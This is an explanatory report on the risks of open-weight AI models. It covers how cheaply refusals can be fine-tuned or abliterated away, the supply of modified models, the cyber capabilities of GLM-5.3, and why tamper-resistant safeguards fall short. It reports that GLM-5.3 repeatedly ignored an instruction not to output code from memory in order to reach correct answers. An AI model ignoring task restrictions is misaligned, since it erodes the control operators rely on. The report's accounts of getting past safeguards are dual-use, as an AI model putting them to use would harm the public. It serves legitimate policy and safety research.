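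The comparison with other open-weight models is the best-supported premise. Without gpt-oss, an attacker in August 2025 could have downloaded Kimi K2 or Qwen3 Thinking and done about as well on most of the tests. Greenblatt agreed that the tests are strong evidence of this.

Judging each new open-weight model only by the risk it adds beyond existing ones would justify almost any release. Suppose each new model scores four points above the best existing one. No single release looks significant, but after ten of them the best score is 40 points higher. Wallace and colleagues warn of this and say that developers should also consider absolute risk.

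The open-weight models available for comparison changed during OpenAI's study. At first, OpenAI compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, and the tuned model generally performed better. Then Alibaba and Moonshot released Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2, and OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss did not significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology. If those two releases had come a month or two later, the same model would have looked like more of an advance.

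Greenblatt guessed that the release would cause around 2,000 additional deaths from bioterrorism in expectation. He still tentatively supported it because he expected it to save more lives than that in the longer term, partly through safety research on the weights. He thought the overall danger of models this capable mattered more than how they compared with rivals' models, since developers who only compare themselves with one another can race to the bottom.

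### Later releases and stronger models

OpenAI later released gpt-oss-safeguard, a set of open-weight models for sorting content according to a written policy. The technical report compares them with the original gpt-oss models on baseline safety evaluations. These evaluations are a much weaker test than malicious fine-tuning, but OpenAI had less reason to repeat that test because the new models build on weights that were already public.

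Developers of more capable open-weight models have a stronger reason to run a worst-case test, and Casper and colleagues call such tests necessary for judging the real risks of open weights. But developers running one today cannot reuse OpenAI's 2025 argument, because other models are now more capable than o3.

Capabilities improved fastest in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reports that scores on capture-the-flag challenges rose from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. That gain came from new models, whereas malicious fine-tuning of gpt-oss had produced no clear gain on such challenges.

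When SecureBio tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026, the model beat every expert score on the biology knowledge tests. Its results on longer practical tasks were strong but less conclusive. The *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* states that the next model scored about 54% on SecureBio's virology test, on which human experts average 22%. Neither model's scores are directly comparable with those of gpt-oss, because gpt-oss cannot process images and took a text-only version of the virology test.

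These models are closed, but open-weight models are only months behind. Epoch AI estimates that GLM-5.3 is about as capable in cybersecurity as closed models from the spring of 2026. If its developer had fine-tuned it for cyberattacks and compared it with o3, it would very likely have scored far higher, but it might still have scored only slightly higher than other recent open-weight models.

Wallace and colleagues expected something like this, writing that if progress continued at a similar pace, even small open-weight models might reach the High level. They wrote that safe releases would then need methods to stop people from retraining a model for certain tasks, along with better defenses in society at large. If an open-weight model already has High-level ability, an attacker would only need to remove its refusals and could skip the expensive part of OpenAI's procedure.

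## What it costs to remove safety training

OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss suggested that safety training affects whether a model answers much more than it affects the model's knowledge. Studies since 2023 have found that outsiders can reverse safety training very cheaply.

### Why refusals are fragile

A model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, from trillions of tokens of text. Safety training comes later, uses far less data, and teaches the model to recognize and decline certain requests. It can do this without erasing the model's knowledge, which Casper and colleagues note is difficult to remove once absorbed. Further training that weakens the tendency to refuse therefore makes that knowledge available again.

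Refusal also seems to be a fairly general behavior rather than a set of separate rules. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes 2024 research that found a small part of a model's internals could determine whether it refused. *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish, 2023) found that the modified model also became more willing to answer requests involving copyright, a category missing from the fine-tuning data.

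Developers can ship an open-weight model with separate filters that block harmful requests and answers, but users can switch these off. In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* stated that safeguards can be "quickly and cheaply removed" from such models. The institute added that people could also take just minutes to undo existing fine-tuning meant to resist tampering, though it was more hopeful about filtering dangerous material out of the training data.

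### Measuring the safety gap

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025), from the AI safety research organization FAR.AI, compares released models with copies whose safeguards the researchers removed. It defines a model's effective dangerous capability as its capacity to give accurate, usable instructions in response to harmful requests. The safety gap is the difference in this capability between the released model and its modified copy.

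A direct measurement would need realistic dangerous requests and expert answers to mark against. The researchers knew of no such test, and publishing one could itself help an attacker. They estimated the capability from two simpler measurements instead:

E = a × c,

where a is the model's accuracy on a proxy test of hazardous knowledge and c is the share of dangerous requests it complies with.

The proxy test has nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions themselves are harmless, so models rarely refuse them. The researchers recorded which of the four options the model gave the highest probability, even if it would otherwise have refused, to keep refusals from affecting the score. They measured compliance separately, with 1,111 open-ended questions about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks, and had another AI model judge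 the responses.

A hypothetical model answers 70% of the proxy questions correctly. It complies with 5% of dangerous requests before its safety training is removed and 95% after. Its effective dangerous capability rises 19-fold, from 0.70 × 0.05 = 0.035 to 0.70 × 0.95 = 0.665, even though the model has learned nothing new. The safety gap is the difference, 0.63.

### Larger models have a larger gap

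The main case study covered five models from Meta's Llama 3 family, with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Accuracy on the biology questions rose with model size, from about 55% to about 85%, and removing the safeguards hardly changed it. But removing them raised compliance with dangerous biology requests from typically under 5% to as much as 95%. The released 70-billion-parameter model was an exception, complying much more often than the other four released models.

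When accuracy stays the same, the gap equals accuracy multiplied by the change in compliance. If compliance went from 5% to 95% at every size, the gap would be about 0.50 for the smallest model and 0.77 for the largest. The gap grows with model size mainly because larger models are more accurate.

Before removal, however, the measure stayed below 0.05 for every model except the 70-billion-parameter one. Anyone who tested only the released versions would see almost no increase in danger between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters. This is the study's most useful result for release decisions, and it supports OpenAI's choice to test a modified gpt-oss. Dombrowski and colleagues found the same growth after removal in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, but caution that two model families are too few to establish a general rule.

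The proxy has other weaknesses. Recognizing the right option is easier than writing correct instructions. The compliance score doesn't measure whether an answer is correct, so multiplying it by accuracy on harmless questions assumes that the model is equally accurate on dangerous ones. If it is less accurate on those, the product overstates the danger.

Guessing also inflates the scores of weak models. A model that knew nothing would still get about 25% of the questions right, so at 95% compliance it would have an "effective dangerous capability" of 0.24. A standard correction for guessing lowers 55% accuracy to 40% and 85% to 80%. Corrected accuracy doubles between the smallest and largest Llama models, while the raw scores rise by only about half. Without this correction, the study probably understates how fast the gap grows.

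The measure is best for comparing models. A value of 0.8 does not mean that a model could guide someone through 80% of an attack, and the study did not test whether people could carry out any of the answers.

### Published costs since 2023

Lermen and colleagues spent less than $200 removing the safety training from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, which was the most capable open-weight model when Meta released it. Also in 2023, Qi, Zeng and colleagues reported in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that they had reversed the safety training of a closed OpenAI model through the company's paid fine-tuning service. *Badllama 3* (2024) reported costs of a few dollars or less for Meta's next generation of models. The most recent figures come from *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (November 2026), which uses a popular nickname for removing a model's refusals.

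| Model | Parameters | Reported cost | Effect | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-Chat, 2023 (history) | 70 billion | under $200 | refusals of harmful requests fell from 95% to 0.6% | Lermen and colleagues |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, 2023 (history; closed) | not public | under $0.20 | complied with nearly any harmful request | Qi and colleagues |
| Llama 3, 2024 (history) | 8 billion | 5 minutes, under $0.50 | safety training largely undone | *Badllama 3* |
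| Llama 3, 2024 (history) | 70 billion | 45 minutes, under $2.50 | safety training largely undone | *Badllama 3* |
| Several models, 2026 | 22–32 billion | median of 18 or 81 minutes, depending on the method | mixed, with at least one failure | *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* |

The cost in the two 70-billion-parameter entries falls 80-fold within a year, partly because the entries cover different expenses. The $200 covered preparing training data as well as renting a processor, while the $2.50 covered only processor time. *Badllama 3* reports that processor time itself fell from hundreds of hours in 2022 to tens of hours in 2023 and minutes in 2024.

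The cost of removal has not clearly fallen since 2024. At $3 per processor-hour, the 2026 runs would cost about $1 to $4 each, similar to the 2024 figures, though for models less than half the size of the larger Llama. Further savings would make little practical difference at these prices. Whether removal still works is now the more important question, and the November results are more mixed than the earlier ones. One technique that had worked on an older model failed on a newer one of similar size from the same developer. The study did not establish why, so the failure is weak evidence that the newer model is robust. The study recommends that auditors try more than one approach before drawing a conclusion.

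The GPT-3.5 entry shows that safety training can be removed even when a model's weights are private. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, uses it to argue that restricting open weights does not fix the underlying weakness, since many companies sell fine-tuning of their closed models. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) accepts that closed models are vulnerable too, but calls removal far cheaper when the weights are public. The table does not support that, because removal cost the least on the closed model. The stronger argument for keeping weights private is that a company selling fine-tuning can screen customers' data and test the resulting model, which the developer of an open-weight model cannot do. Qi and colleagues told OpenAI about their findings before publishing so that it could improve its defenses.

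### What the costs leave out

These figures are for changing a model, and running one can cost much more. One current open-weight model, with 2.8 trillion parameters, is a download of about 1.56 terabytes, according to Forkast. Holding it in memory takes at least 20 H100 processors with 80 gigabytes each, which rent for about $60 an hour in total at $3 per processor. An individual could afford that for an afternoon, but a month would cost more than $40,000.

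Safety training is also harder to remove from larger models. Dombrowski and colleagues could not modify the 405-billion-parameter Llama on their eight H100s with their standard software, so they wrote a separate program and worked on a compressed copy. The low costs in the table therefore do not show that anyone could modify the largest models of 2026 for a few dollars.

Published costs usually leave out the researchers' time and failed attempts. Specialists did this early work, and someone without their training would have needed much longer. Expertise matters less now that free software automates the process. In WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, says that removal used to be a job for a senior data scientist at a leading lab, and that anyone with internet access and a laptop costing about $400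 can now do it. That can be true only of small models, since such a laptop couldn't hold a large one. eWeek's *Researchers Strip AI Guardrails From Google, Meta Models in Minutes* reports that Alice and the *Financial Times* used such software to remove the safeguards from Google and Meta open-weight models in minutes.

In another respect, the figures overstate the cost, because anyone can download a copy that somebody else has already modified.

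### Damage to other abilities

Lermen and colleagues found no sign that removing the refusals made their model less capable, and so less useful to an attacker. Their modified 70-billion-parameter model scored 63% on MMLU, up from 62%, and 83% on HellaSwag, up from 82%. Qi and colleagues also reported that their modified models remained capable at ordinary tasks and did slightly better on some.

Dombrowski and colleagues compared written answers with multiple-choice scores and found more damage in the written answers. They asked each model 100 harmless trivia questions and had another AI model grade the responses. After one type of removal, quality typically fell by 10 to 30 percentage points, with smaller losses in larger models. After another type, it stayed about the same. A test with 100 questions can't reliably detect differences much below 10 points, so it may have missed small losses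 in the second case.

These findings are compatible because MMLU and HellaSwag are multiple-choice tests, and in the FAR.AI study multiple-choice accuracy also did not reveal the decline in written answers. Some modified models are probably worse than their benchmark scores suggest. But removing safety training does not inevitably damage a model, and the damage was smallest in the large models that matter most for misuse, so developers cannot rely on this damage as a safeguard.

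### Losing safety training by accident

People who fine-tune a model for harmless purposes can also weaken its refusals without meaning to. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on a widely used collection of ordinary instructions and answers, then gave it 330 requests that Meta's or OpenAI's usage policies prohibit. GPT-4, acting as judge, gave 31.8% of the responses the worst possible rating for harmfulness, a larger share than for the original model. Deliberately removing the safety training raised the share to 91.8% in one experiment.

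The researchers suggest two explanations. Training on new examples can make a model forget what it learned earlier, as Harmon and colleagues found for other abilities. Refusing also conflicts with being helpful, so a model trained on thousands of helpful answers and no refusals may become more inclined to answer everything. In both GPT-3.5 Turbo and a small Llama 2 model, refusals of requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning weakened more than others.

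Mixing examples of refusals into the harmless data helped only partly. With 500 examples, the share of responses with the worst rating fell from 31.8% to 19.7%. With 1,000, it was 22.1%, so adding more brought no further improvement.

*Safety Offset Learning* (2026), which summarizes later research, confirms that harmless fine-tuning can weaken safety training and adds that the choice of examples matters. A developer therefore cannot assume a dataset is safe to train on just because it contains nothing harmful.

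Accidental loss of safety training is a particular concern for decentralized post-training, because most people who modify open-weight models want a better model and have no interest in its refusals. The Open LLM Leaderboard tested knowledge, reasoning and instruction following but not refusals, so a fine-tune could climb the ranking while losing its safety training. PostTrainBench does not check refusals either. If the developer then publishes the model or builds a product on it, users may rely on safeguards that no longer work. Qi and colleagues warn that an education company adapting a model for a school tutoring app should not simply rely on the original model's safety. A well-meaning developer can address this fairly easily by testing refusals again after every round of training.

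### The supply of modified models

Most people who want a model without refusals can download one. Stokel-Walker reports that in July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models labeled as having had their safeguards removed. In May, WYSU reported that over 6,000 models had one such label, compared with about 600 in 2024. The two reports' counts cover different labels, so the difference between them doesn't measure growth from May to July, but the roughly tenfold rise since 2024 is for a single label.

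Hugging Face already had more than two million public models in 2025, according to Gomes, so these labeled models make up about 0.3% or less. Their count is a poor measure of use, since one popular model can have more users than a thousand obscure ones, and many uploads may be variants of the same original. It also leaves out models that lost their safety training by accident, because nobody labels those.

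Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorized access or generate malicious code. A model that answers every request does not clearly break this rule, even if it will write malicious code when asked. Enforcement also looks uneven in clearer cases. In early October, the company took down a model whose name advertised it for cyberattacks, but Stokel-Walker found others with similar marketing still available in November. The company did not respond to questions about why it had removed only that one.

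Taking modified models down would not stop a determined criminal, who could remove the safeguards without help. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts this but sees a difference between one criminal removing them and a platform distributing the modified model to everyone. The costs in the table support both points, since removal is cheap for someone who knows how to do it, but a ready-made copy can also be used by people who would never try. Stricter rules might push the supply elsewhere, and the developer of one popular removal program told NPR that he is working to keep it available if platforms start deleting modified models.

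### Legitimate uses and evidence of misuse

Security researchers need models that will discuss attacks, and Schwartz says that unrestricted models can also help catch criminals. Police might use one to simulate a terrorist attack, according to Samuel Hunter of NCITE, a counterterrorism research consortium at the University of Nebraska at Omaha. Ordinary users complain that safety training makes models refuse innocent questions. The removal program's developer compares AI models to search engines and objects to a few large companies deciding what everyone may ask. None of these arguments requires making every modified model available to anyone, but a platform would find it hard to tell a security researcher from an attacker.

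Modified image generators provide the clearest evidence of harm. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. They also cite text models fine-tuned for malicious tasks.

For text models, public evidence of actual use is mostly anecdotal. WYSU describes a person in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack on a building. On a cybercrime forum, one user asked how to get around a model's safeguards to make scam calls, and another recommended software that removes such safeguards. Neither case shows that a modified model helped anyone commit a crime. By July 2026, counterterrorism researchers had recorded more than 30 real plots and attacks in which AI gave practical help, but that total covers AI tools in general, with no separate count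 for modified models.

Some of this harm would happen without modified models, since people have also planned violence using popular chatbots with their safeguards in place. Hunter worries more about models encouraging violence than about the information they provide. In NCITE's demonstrations, some modified models responded enthusiastically to talk of building a bomb, which could push an isolated person further toward violence. The FAR.AI measure would not capture this effect because it covers only compliance and correct answers.

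The small number of documented cases is weak evidence that misuse is rare. Since nobody monitors models on private computers, investigators usually learn of a case only when somebody boasts about it or the police seize a device.

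## GLM-5.3: a delayed release and its modified copies

OpenAI's fine-tuning hardly improved gpt-oss at cyberattacks, but Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was already good at them when the company published its weights in August 2026.

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14 but held back the weights. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company warned the model was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws, and that it would therefore spend two weeks testing the model and strengthening its safeguards first. In the meantime, only selected security partners could use it, in controlled settings. A statement quoted by traeai gives Z.ai's reason as "clear dual-use risks", since a skill that helps people fix software also helps them break into it.

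Z.ai published the weights on August 28. *Open weights, no brakes*, a blog post on the release (Vonk, 2026), reports that modified versions were online within days.

Z.ai had described three layers of protection, according to a news report by Baptista and Chen: systems that screen risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. The company designed them to allow bug fixing, teaching and authorized security testing. Only the refusal training is part of the weights, so people who run the model themselves can leave out the screening and monitoring.

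The license adds little protection. Anyone may run, fine-tune and sell the model, and only organizations with annual revenue above $10 billion need a security review to offer it as a service, according to ifeng's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026).

### Where the cyber skill came from

GLM-5.3's gains over its June predecessor, GLM-5.2, all came from about two months of Z.ai's own post-training. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3: offene Gewichte, 217 GB Minimum* (2026) reports the scores below from Z.ai's model card. CyberGym tests whether a model can find known flaws, and ExploitBench and ExploitGym test whether it can turn flaws into working attacks (exploits).

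| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 77.2 | 84.5 |
| ExploitBench | 24.4 | 54.4 |
| ExploitGym, two hours | 29 | 105 |
| ExploitGym, six hours | 39 | 130 |

The model got slightly better at finding flaws and far better at exploiting them. It scored less than a point above the closed models Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, but remained behind both at exploitation.

Z.ai's model card calls the cyber capability "emergent" and says it developed faster than the company expected. Axios reports that Z.ai specifically trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practice cyber tasks in controlled environments. Both accounts can be true if Z.ai trained the model to find flaws and it became better at exploiting them than the company had planned. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* attributes all of the model's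 gains to expanded reinforcement learning and synthetic practice environments.

The people who later modified GLM-5.3 only removed its refusals. Unlike with Composer, the developer did the resource-intensive work, and outsiders needed few resources to make the model usable for any purpose.

### Four outside assessments

CAISI, the US government's testing center, published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on September 17. It called the model "the most cyber-capable open-weight model released to date" and put it about four months behind the best American models on a combined measure, according to Vonk. GLM-5.3 scored 61.1% on ExploitBench, where the best American result was 100%, and 9.4% on ExploitGym, where the best was 44.4%.

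Anthropic followed on September 29 with *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), which compares the model with Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had announced five months earlier and released only to trusted defenders. Vonk gives the results of two tests. In the first, ExploitBench, each model had to build a complete exploit for known bugs in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. The second test had 100 tasks, each requiring the model to take full control of an open-source program. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4% and Mythos Preview in 6%, while GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored zero.

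Neither difference between GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview is statistically meaningful. On ExploitBench, their success rates were 12.2% and 13.7%, and if the attempts were independent, the standard error of that 1.5-point difference would be about 2.3 points. Anthropic reads the zeros as a sign that GLM-5.3 has crossed a threshold, but they could also be due to chance. If GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 were equally able and made one attempt at each task, all four successes would come from the same model about one time in eight. The jump on Z.ai's own exploitation tests is better evidence that GLM-5.3 is stronger than GLM-5.2.

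An Anthropic researcher also pointed GLM-5.3 at a local copy of a popular browser for a day and spent less than an hour supervising it. The model found several previously unknown bugs and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. In another session, a smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, built a working attack from a known Chrome bug in eight hours, with 20 minutes of human attention. The run would have cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices. These are single successes by expert users, so they show that the models can produce such attacks but not how often they succeed.

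In late October the security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on longer attacks. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the 13 scenarios, which Irregular built from real incidents. In each one, the model had to choose a line of attack, carry out steps that depended on one another, and recover when something failed. GLM-5.3 completed three scenarios at least once. In those three, it used one compromised application to get into internal services, coordinated work across several machines, and wrote and repaired its own scripts to extract the target data.

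This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model, though GLM-5.3 still trailed the leaders, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). The scores are not directly comparable with those from OpenAI's 2025 study, where every model failed the simulated-network exercises, because the scenarios differ. Still, an open-weight model can now complete at least some attacks of this kind.

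Japan's AI Safety Institute published the fourth assessment on October 30. It found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). That agrees with Z.ai's ExploitBench scores, which rose by a factor of 2.2.

### Why the figures differ

GLM-5.3 scored 12.2% on ExploitBench when Anthropic tested it and 61.1% when CAISI did. Anthropic's score is the share of all attempts that produced a complete exploit, while CAISI took the best of three attempts at each task and gave partial credit.

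The best-of-three rule can explain only part of the gap. At the 12.2% per-attempt success rate in Anthropic's test, the pass@k formula gives a 32% chance of at least one success in three tries if every task is equally hard. Real tasks vary in difficulty, which lowers the figure because repeat successes on an easy task don't count, so 32% is the most that three attempts could produce. If the other test conditions were similar, the remaining 29 points or more must come from partial credit, which CAISI gives for a partly built exploit and Anthropic does not.

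The organizations also compared GLM-5.3 with different models. Anthropic used only Mythos Preview, a model from the spring, while CAISI used the best American score on each test. The perfect ExploitBench score probably came from a stronger model than Mythos Preview, since a model that completes 13.7% of its attempts would finish at most about a third of the tasks in three tries. GLM-5.3 can therefore be nearly level with Mythos Preview and still clearly behind the best American models.

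| Assessment | Test | How it counted success | GLM-5.3 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | ExploitBench | best of three attempts, with partial credit | 61.1% | 100% (best US score) |
| CAISI | ExploitGym | best of three attempts, with partial credit | 9.4% | 44.4% (best US score) |
| Anthropic | ExploitBench | every attempt, complete exploits only | 12.2% | 13.7% (Mythos Preview) |
| Anthropic | 100 open-source tasks | full control of the program only | 4% | 6% (Mythos Preview) |
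| Irregular | 13 multi-stage attacks | completed at least once | 3 of 13 | best open-weight result so far |

CAISI and Anthropic switched off the American models' safeguards for these tests, so the comparisons measure only ability. These results overstate what most people can get from the closed models, which refuse such work or are available only to vetted users. Irregular used GLM-5.3 as Z.ai released it, and the model refused none of the tasks.

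The success rate per attempt is the most informative of these numbers for judging misuse. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts, or about once every eight tries. Mythos Preview averages about seven tries per working exploit, which is hardly an advantage for someone preparing an exploit against a private copy of a browser.

### Answers from memory

Irregular also found a reason to doubt some of the high scores. In a separate test, it planted vulnerabilities in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. A review found that code the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to about 80% of the successful runs. A model that remembers the original code can spot the planted change by comparison, without understanding why it is dangerous. In some runs, though, the remembered code only supported a conclusion the model had already reached, so the share of successes that depended on memory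 is below 80%.

This could inflate scores on any test that uses well-known open-source code, including both of Anthropic's. It probably affects the ranking less, because Irregular has seen closed models do the same. Memory is also a poor explanation for the unknown browser bugs that GLM-5.3 found in Anthropic's session.

Irregular explicitly told the model not to output code from memory, but the model repeatedly did so and reached correct answers that way. Pogorelec reports that Irregular advises operators to check how well the model follows task restrictions before giving it more access or autonomy. The risk that the model will ignore restrictions affects well-meaning users too, and it exists in the official release as well as in modified copies.

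### The cost of removing the refusals

Anthropic itself removed the safety training to measure the cost. Vonk reports that this took about 2,200 GPU hours, or roughly $4,400. The original model refused over 90% of clearly harmful requests, and the modified one refused between 2% and 12%. Its performance on science questions did not fall. Anthropic estimated that an experienced team would need about 600 GPU hours, or $1,200.

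Compliance rose from under 10% to between 88% and 98%. On Dombrowski and colleagues' measure, the model's effective dangerous capability increased about ninefold or more. But the science questions do not show that the modified model kept all its skill at long cyber tasks.

The removal cost $4,400, more than 20 times what Lermen and colleagues spent on Llama 2 and over a thousand times the processor cost that *Badllama 3* reported for a 70-billion-parameter model. Much of the increase must come from the model's size. eWeek says GLM-5.3's base model has 700 billion parameters, although *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* gives 320 billion. Inexperience also raised the cost, since Anthropic estimates that a practiced team could skip nearly three quarters of the work.

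Removing refusals therefore costs more for large models, as FAR.AI's difficulties with the biggest Llama had suggested, but the cost would not deter a criminal group or even a determined individual. OpenAI's worst-case study assumed an adversary who could spend several million dollars on fine-tuning. About a thousandth of that is enough to remove GLM-5.3's refusals, because Z.ai had already paid for the training that the adversary would otherwise need.

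People who download a modified copy avoid this cost but still have to run the model. According to Vonk, the weights come in 141 files and need data-center hardware. KIberblick puts the minimum memory at 217 gigabytes, which would require three H100 processors. Renting them costs about $9 an hour, at $3 each. If the model has 700 billion parameters, this minimum must refer to a heavily compressed version, which may be less capable.

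The official version's safeguards are also fairly easy to bypass. Fasano and colleagues got past them in 64% to 100% of simulated tests with simple techniques, some of which leave the weights unchanged. They report that the same attacks failed against Claude with its safeguards on. But according to Vonk, two of the three techniques need access that Anthropic's API does not give, so the difference in results is mostly evidence for keeping weights closed and only weak evidence that Anthropic trains its models to refuse more reliably.

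Irregular's tests add to the doubt because the model refused none of 13 simulated attacks, even though it refuses over 90% of clearly harmful requests. One likely explanation is that Z.ai trained it to help with authorized security testing, which the scenarios resembled. If so, the refusals mainly stop people who openly state a harmful purpose.

### Whether the two weeks helped

Fasano and colleagues write that Z.ai released GLM-5.3 "without meaningful safeguards", while Z.ai says it spent two weeks on safety evaluation and hardening. Vonk points out that both statements can be true, since whatever refusals the company added in that time turned out to be removable.

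The delay was more useful as a head start for security partners, who could use the model to look for flaws in their own products before attackers had it. Anthropic had done the same on a larger scale with Project Glasswing, in which trusted defenders used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. AISI similarly describes the lag between closed and open models as time for defenders with access to the best closed systems to act before the same capabilities become available without the same safeguards. Glasswing's participants had more than four months before Z.ai published comparable weights, but Z.ai's partners had two weeks, which is short for finding a flaw, writing a fix and getting users to install it.

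Z.ai's case for not waiting longer was that advanced defensive tools should be available to open-source developers and smaller security teams, not only to the organizations that a few closed-model companies select. Many of those teams maintain software that others depend on. The company said its own tests with GLM-5.3 had found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 projects, including 1,097 of medium or high severity and some that were about 40 years old, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026).

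Z.ai reported those numbers itself, and the flaws found still have to be fixed. The argument has some force, though, because GLM-5.3 is strongest at finding flaws, which is the part of the work defenders need most. But the argument supports wide access to the model more than it supports the modified copies. The official version already helps with security work and refused none of Irregular's attack scenarios, so few defenders would need a copy with the refusals removed.

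### Commercial interests

Anthropic has a commercial reason to call GLM-5.3 dangerous. It sells access to closed models, GLM-5.3 is a cheap competitor, and the post ends with a request for governments to test the model's successors. Vonk, who generally favors models that people run themselves, thinks the concern can be both genuine and convenient. Three days after Z.ai's announcement, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also warned about open-weight models with cyber skills near the state of the art. OpenAI competes with Z.ai as well.

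Two government bodies, CAISI and Japan's institute, support the main finding about capability, so it does not depend on either company. Z.ai also published large gains on exploitation tests. It has a commercial reason to report high scores, but its result on ExploitBench was lower than CAISI's. Anthropic's claims about near-parity with Mythos Preview and the cost of removing safety training have less independent support. The claimed cost is at least plausible, because modified copies appeared quickly and others had modified earlier models cheaply.

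### Attacks since the release

In August, Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, called GLM-5.3 "another step towards the inevitable proliferation of very strong cyber capabilities", as traeai quotes him. In October he pointed out that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. This is a fair challenge to the strongest warnings. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that security researchers had voiced similar fears about GLM-5.2 in June. If cheap access to such capabilities led quickly to major attacks, some sign might have emerged by the autumn.

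But October was only one to two months after Z.ai published the weights. An attacker needs time to set up the model, find a target and get in, and victims often discover a break-in long after it happened. A count of known attacks in October would miss most of those in progress.

Tracing attacks to the model is a more lasting problem, because nobody monitors private copies of GLM-5.3 and investigators usually can't tell from an exploit which model wrote it. If they could trace one in ten AI-assisted attacks to a particular model, there would still be a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) that they would trace none of ten attacks made with GLM-5.3.

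The absence of attributed attacks in October is therefore some evidence against an immediate wave of large, obvious attacks, but very little evidence about smaller or quieter use. Waiting longer would reduce the problem of delay, but it wouldn't make attacks easier to attribute. Better evidence would have to come from other sources, such as attackers' seized computers or the records of companies that rent out processors.

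## Filtered training data and other tamper-resistant safeguards

Anthropic spent about $4,400 removing the refusals that Z.ai had trained into GLM-5.3. A developer who wants to publish weights safely needs that cost to be much higher. Casper and colleagues point out that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards. The realistic aim is therefore tamper resistance, which means making safeguards take so much further training to remove that few people would bother.

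Developers can try to make open-weight models resist tampering by training a finished model so that its safeguards survive later training, or by keeping hazardous material out of the pretraining data so that there is less to recover.

### Unlearning in a finished model

Ordinary safety training teaches a model to refuse. Unlearning methods try to make the hazardous knowledge itself unusable. One of them, RMU, works on the model's internal activity, the numbers that its layers compute while it reads a text. If h₀(x) is the activity for text x before unlearning and h(x) is the activity afterwards, training lowers

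L = ‖h(x_hazardous) − cu‖² + α‖h(x_harmless) − h₀(x_harmless)‖²,

where u is a fixed random direction and c and α are constants. The first term pushes the activity for hazardous text toward a meaningless pattern, and the second keeps the activity for harmless text as it was. A related method, circuit breaking, turns the activity for hazardous text at right angles to its original direction. Other defenses simulate tampering during training and teach the model to withstand it.

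Developers of such defenses often report that they resist training on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. According to Casper and colleagues, when other researchers test the defenses, the best survive only several hundred steps of fine-tuning (each step is one update of the weights). Those that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

This is probably because this training leaves most of the knowledge in place. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier research that describes fine-tuning as a "wrapper" around abilities that remain underneath. Further training then only has to remove the wrapper.

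### Why defenses looked stronger than they were

A safeguard that resists one kind of tampering can fail against another. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (2026) examined three open-weight models, including two with safeguards meant to be hard to remove, and found that tampering without any training still greatly increased harmful responses. *TamperBench* (2026) reports that studies of tamper resistance are hard to compare because they use different attacks, assumptions and measurements. It tests 21 open-weight models against the same nine kinds of tampering.

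Many tests were also short. O'Brien and colleagues list ten earlier studies that fine-tuned protected models to bring out biology knowledge. Four of them stopped at 20 steps or fewer, and the longest ran for 3,000. Twenty steps can be enough to show that a safeguard fails, but a safeguard surviving them is very weak evidence that it would withstand more training.

The number of steps can be misleading because one step may use a single example or more than a hundred. A test of 500 steps with 128 examples each uses 64,000 examples, while a test of 3,000 steps with one example each uses only 3,000.

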